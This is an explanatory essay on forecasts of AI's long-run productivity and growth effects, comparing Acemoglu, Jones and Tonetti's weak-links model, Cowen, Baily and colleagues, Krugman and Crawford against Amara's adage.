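The absence of AI gains from national statistics is weak evidence for Acemoglu's estimate. Productivity growth varies by far more than 0.07 points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody could detect the gain he predicts. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would take several years to become noticeable. Only Korinek's extreme scenario, at about 2.1 points a year, should be easy to notice, though most of that gain could come late in the period.

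Solow's remark is also a poor precedent for expecting the gains to stay small, because the productivity boom from information technology began within about ten years of it. The missing gains are reasonable evidence that AI's effects are slow, but not of how large those effects will be.

### What the paper leaves out after year ten

Acemoglu's calculation estimates a level effect at a single date and gives no path for the years before or after. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds one by combining his framework with a timetable based on how earlier technologies spread.

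If AI never improved and firms eventually automated every exposed task, Acemoglu's inputs would imply a total gain of 2.9%. A gain of 0.66%, or 23% of that total, would arrive by year ten, whereas the slow technology in the S-curve example had delivered only 5% of its final gain by then. His inputs therefore imply a small long-run effect if they stay fixed forever. But he chose them for a ten-year forecast, and he left out the two developments most likely to matter later.

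Acemoglu's estimate leaves out major scientific discoveries. He mentions AI's work on protein folding and new crystal structures and allows that AI could have "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science", but he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. That judgement looks less safe now. Moll and Imas, for example, cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in AI's capabilities has begun. Acemoglu could still be right about productivity in 2034 even if he is wrong about the science, because a proof does not raise output by itself and a new drug or material takes years to reach the market. He would have much less reason to leave scientific discovery out of a forecast for 2054.

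Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new tasks, though he writes that they could raise productivity more than automation does. He concludes that larger gains, and better results for wages and inequality, will probably depend on them.

He also warns that some new tasks do harm, such as making deepfakes or designing addictive social media. To show how such tasks could distort GDP, he uses a study which found that people would pay to use Instagram and TikTok while others used them, but would prefer that nobody did. By his reading, each user brings in about $53 a month in revenue and loses welfare worth $19. If activities of this kind added 2% to GDP, people would be worse off by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative, and social media may be a poor guide to what AI will do. But the exercise does show that AI could greatly raise measured output in the long run without benefiting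 people by as much.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Since 2024 Acemoglu has said more about the long run, nearly always in terms of choices about how to build AI. In Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, he warned that the industry might deliver "none of the transformative potential of AI" but all of the lost jobs and manipulation, though he thought it was not too late to change course. In the July 2026 essay, he likewise says that AI's potential is enormous and at risk of being wasted.

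The alternative he wants is AI that gives people abilities they did not have before. In a paper of February 2026, whose abstract himaginary (2026), in *親労働者人工知能の構築*, quotes, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson divide technologies into five types according to whether they:

- make labour more productive
- make capital more productive
- automate tasks
- let less expert workers do expert work
- create new tasks

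They think only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because it produces demand for new kinds of human expertise. For example, a tool that predicts where a pupil will struggle lets a teacher do something new, while an automated tutor might replace the teacher.

Acemoglu thinks companies neglect such tools because of their existing business models, the market power of a few large firms, a low opinion of human skill, and a fixation on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can). His remedies include taxing labour and capital at the same rate, taxing digital advertising, subsidising demonstration projects and creating markets for expert data. Companies market AI agents as replacements for people, which he calls "a losing proposition" in MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*.

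A company's choices can waste a good technology for a long time. One of Acemoglu's examples is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was 95% accurate in 1997. Because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing and incompatible software, consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades. But speech recognition eventually became common, so the case is better evidence of a long delay than of a permanent loss.

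Acemoglu accepts that automation alone could produce very large gains, but he told Fortune (2026) that for those "we really, really need something close to AGI". This fits his formula, in which the gain would be 14.4% if AI could profitably do every task in the economy at the original saving, and far higher with larger savings. He doubts that the current approach will get that close to AGI. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he suggests that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", which malfunctions more as people demand more of it. The economist Joshua Gans, who compiled the exchange, replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. If Gans is right, unreliability might make such AI dangerous without keeping its economic effect small.

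Acemoglu's low estimate is therefore compatible with a large long-run effect. The 2024 paper covers only ten years, and he has since said that a large effect depends on new tasks or something close to AGI. In the exchange with Gans, he agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" and argues that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction. Amara's adage raises three questions, and on the one about near-term expectations, he answers that they are too high. He thinks the size of the long-run effect depends on what people choose to build, but he estimates neither the probability that they will choose well nor the gain if they do.

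He only partly answers whether the effect will exceed expectations. He writes that, on present trends, AI's benefits will fall far short of what industry insiders expect, which is the opposite of the long-run half of the adage. He does think people undervalue AI that would work alongside them. But that kind of AI may never be built, so undervaluing it is different from underestimating the effect AI will actually have.

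## What do others who expect slow effects say about the long run?

Acemoglu relies on a theorem that is exact only for small cost savings. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti consider the extreme case, in which a machine can do a task in unlimited amounts at no cost. They find that the economy gains surprisingly little until machines can do almost every task.

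### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti assume that production involves many tasks, all of them essential. Suppose a delivery takes 100 minutes, two of which the driver spends on paperwork. Software that does the paperwork instantly cuts the job to 98 minutes, so the driver can make about 2% more deliveries. Improving the software further wouldn't increase deliveries, because driving, the weak link, now takes up all the time.

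For a whole economy, let $s$ be a task's share of output. Making the task free multiplies output by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At $\sigma = 1/2$ the formula reduces to $1/(1-s)$, as in the delivery example. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%, once. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is only about 0.9%.

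They also consider a much larger change, in which machines do half of all paid work, roughly the part a person could do remotely on a computer. That work accounts for a third of GDP. Making it free would raise GDP by just under a fifth if $\sigma$ is 0.3, but more than triple it if $\sigma$ is 0.75. Nobody has observed an economy in which work worth a third of GDP became free, so any value of $\sigma$ for a change that large is an extrapolation.

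To project growth, the model needs several more assumptions:

- The list of tasks never changes.
- Either workers or machines can do a given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.
- People get better at a task by 0.5% a year, and machines improve several percentage points faster.
- Automation speeds up research as well as ordinary production, and research in turn improves the machines.

Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks rules out the new tasks that Acemoglu considers the best hope for large gains. They treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In their model, adding an essential task could even reduce output, because it would be another possible weak link.

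Some of the inputs are rough. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% by "introspection", and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks done by machines. The estimates were 33% for 1950 and 81% for 2023. On these figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the estimates overstate the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

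### From 2.5% growth to an explosion

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. They also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures are preliminary, and Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth of 13% in 2040 instead. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2%, well above what the American economy has achieved, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

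Long-run growth depends on how many tasks machines can never do. If there are none, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In a middle case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth slowly rises towards 19% a year if automation continues at its historical pace.

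At that pace, no one could tell from growth figures over the next 75 years which of the three paths the economy is on. Even with a permanent limit, output could still rise a lot. By the formula, unlimited automation of 95% of tasks would make the economy about 3.6 times as rich.

Jones's prediction is more definite than the model's. In a talk to Stanford alumni, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He argues that an effect can still be large if it takes thirty years instead of five. He compares this long-run effect with the internet's rather than with what people now expect of AI.

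### AI that replaces whole workers

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that human labour will remain the weak link. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably spend several more decades doing work such as helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that AI will outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040.

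The model gives the same result if one grants the premise. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also finds that it is hard to construct a scenario with full automation but no explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The disagreement is therefore mainly about when machines will be able to do everything. Bayesian Investor's date depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of this decade. Bayesian Investor infers this partly from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which is weak evidence about physical work.

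The economist Tyler Cowen replies that labour is only one of the limits on growth. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he says that stronger AI only makes the shortcomings of everything else matter more, including energy, regulation, data and slow institutions. Bayesian Investor accepts that limits such as energy will remain after 2030, but still expects very fast growth. Cowen's point is a good reason to doubt infinite income, but it does not show that growth would stay near 2%.

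Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how Jones and Tonetti's model handles research. The model assumes a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be most profitable. The model also cannot represent recursive self-improvement, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas.

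Jones and Tonetti's model includes a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, and the growth explosion still takes about 40 years in the fast case. But their simulations leave out a separate loop within AI research, so they cannot show that it would be slow. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions to the model is much easier than building them.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. If digital workers could do only computer work, Jones and Tonetti's calculation would limit the direct gain to just under a fifth at their preferred $\sigma$. But digital workers could also do research, and that calculation holds everything else fixed.

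### Half a percentage point a year

In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual American growth. He reasoned that the world has many more potential researchers and innovators than it once did, yet American growth was higher in the 1960s than in recent years. He concluded that more intelligence does not easily turn into more output.

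Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, adds an argument from cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. Much of American GDP already comes from government or government-subsidised sectors, which he expects to adopt AI slowly or use it badly. He argues that their share will grow as other sectors become more efficient.

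Half a point of extra growth a year would raise GDP by about 5% over ten years, compared with the roughly 1% that Acemoglu expects. Cowen calculates that over fifty years it would raise American income per person from $80,000 to almost $275,000, which is 28% more than the figure of almost $215,000 without it.

Cowen's estimate has changed little as AI has improved. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. His steady estimate is consistent with his view that the bottlenecks lie outside AI, but it is unclear what AI would have to do to change his mind. The median forecasts in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' survey also imply a boost of about half a percentage point, so most people would not have underestimated an effect of that size.

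### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

An extra half point of productivity growth a year adds up to a large gain only if it lasts. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention by how long they raise productivity growth. The light bulb, for example, had a level effect. It made work safer and easier to see, but the boost to growth ended once every workplace had one.

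The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer effect because it was a general-purpose technology that kept improving and led to further inventions. Each of these gave a temporary boost like the light bulb's, and the boosts overlapped. Baily and colleagues use the microscope as an example of inventions that make research more productive. They think such an invention can raise growth for even longer, because it makes every later discovery easier.

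"Generative AI at the Crossroads" finds substantial evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making discoveries, like the microscope. It calls this an encouraging sign that generative AI will raise productivity, but says the effect on growth depends on how fast businesses adopt it, and adoption has historically been slow. It also allows that generative AI may prove no more important than earlier information technology. The classification is evidence that the effect will last, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be.

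Jones gives a reason to doubt the optimistic reading. According to Conversable Economist's summary of his 2026 article, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that saw the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer. Many of the new technologies also made research more productive, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. They may have kept it from falling, which would be a large effect but wouldn't show up as a change in the rate.

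### How the computer boom ended

Baily and colleagues list computers and the internet as general-purpose technologies, but Krugman describes the productivity boom from these technologies as fading early. People often cite the slow start of earlier technologies as a reason for patience with AI, but information technology started slowly and then had a much shorter boom than people had hoped for.

Jones notes that a phone today has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of the American economy has never risen above a few percent. One explanation, based on the weak-links model, is that computing became so cheap that further price drops added little, and people still had to decide what to compute. AI could run into the same limit if it only makes certain tasks cheap, but it could avoid that limit by taking over the decisions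 as well.

After the boom ended, the economy was still richer than it would have been without computers, but the end of the boom shows that a widely used technology need not keep raising growth. Krugman does not predict that AI will disappoint in the same way. He considers it "certainly not a passing fad" and thinks there is even more room for argument about the long run than about whether today's investment is a bubble. In an earlier essay, *The Economics of Technological Change*, Krugman (2026) said he had "no special insights" into what AI will do.

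### A fourth economic age

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes the study of technological progress, expects a slow transition but has the most ambitious long-run view of the five. In Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, he describes the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. An astute observer, he writes, might have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses everywhere, but two centuries later farmers were still ploughing with horses.

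Crawford expects AI to need improvements and adaptations like those steam power needed, and guesses that the transition will take decades. He agrees with Cowen that the next few years will bring only modest gains. Early steam engines produced an up-and-down motion that suited pumps but not grindstones, so for a time the best way to run a factory by steam was to pump water upstream and let it flow back over a water wheel. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station.

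Crawford thinks those decades could end in a new economic age. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter of his book, he points out that growth has sped up with each age. Stone-age economies grew by less than 0.01% a year, farming societies by less than 1% and industrial ones by a few percent. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would bring sustained growth of 10% or more. He argues that AI is the best candidate to start it because it could do for mental work what engines did for physical work.

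Three ages are a very small sample from which to infer a fourth. Crawford's argument also has a gap. He says AI need not be able to do every human task to transform the economy, and the steam engine is evidence for this. But he explains sustained double-digit growth by suggesting that production might no longer need labour at all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually becomes very slow if even a few essential tasks still need people. Cheap, abundant intelligence could therefore raise output by a very large amount without permanently raising its growth rate.

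Crawford's steam engine example also fits only half of the adage, because his imagined observer overestimates the short-run effect but is right about the long-run one.

### Where the five stand on Amara's adage

| | Are near-term expectations too high? | Will the long-run effect be large? | Will it be larger than people now expect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Yes, because weak links delay the gains | Jones says yes; the model allows anything from 0.5% growth to an explosion | No answer |
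| Cowen | Yes | Yes, if half a point a year lasts for decades | Not by the survey forecasts, which are similar |
| Baily and colleagues | Undecided, though adoption is usually slow | Probably lasting, but of unknown size | No answer |
| Krugman | Undecided | Undecided | No answer |
| Crawford | Yes | Yes, possibly a new economic age | No direct answer, but growth of 10% would far exceed the survey forecasts |
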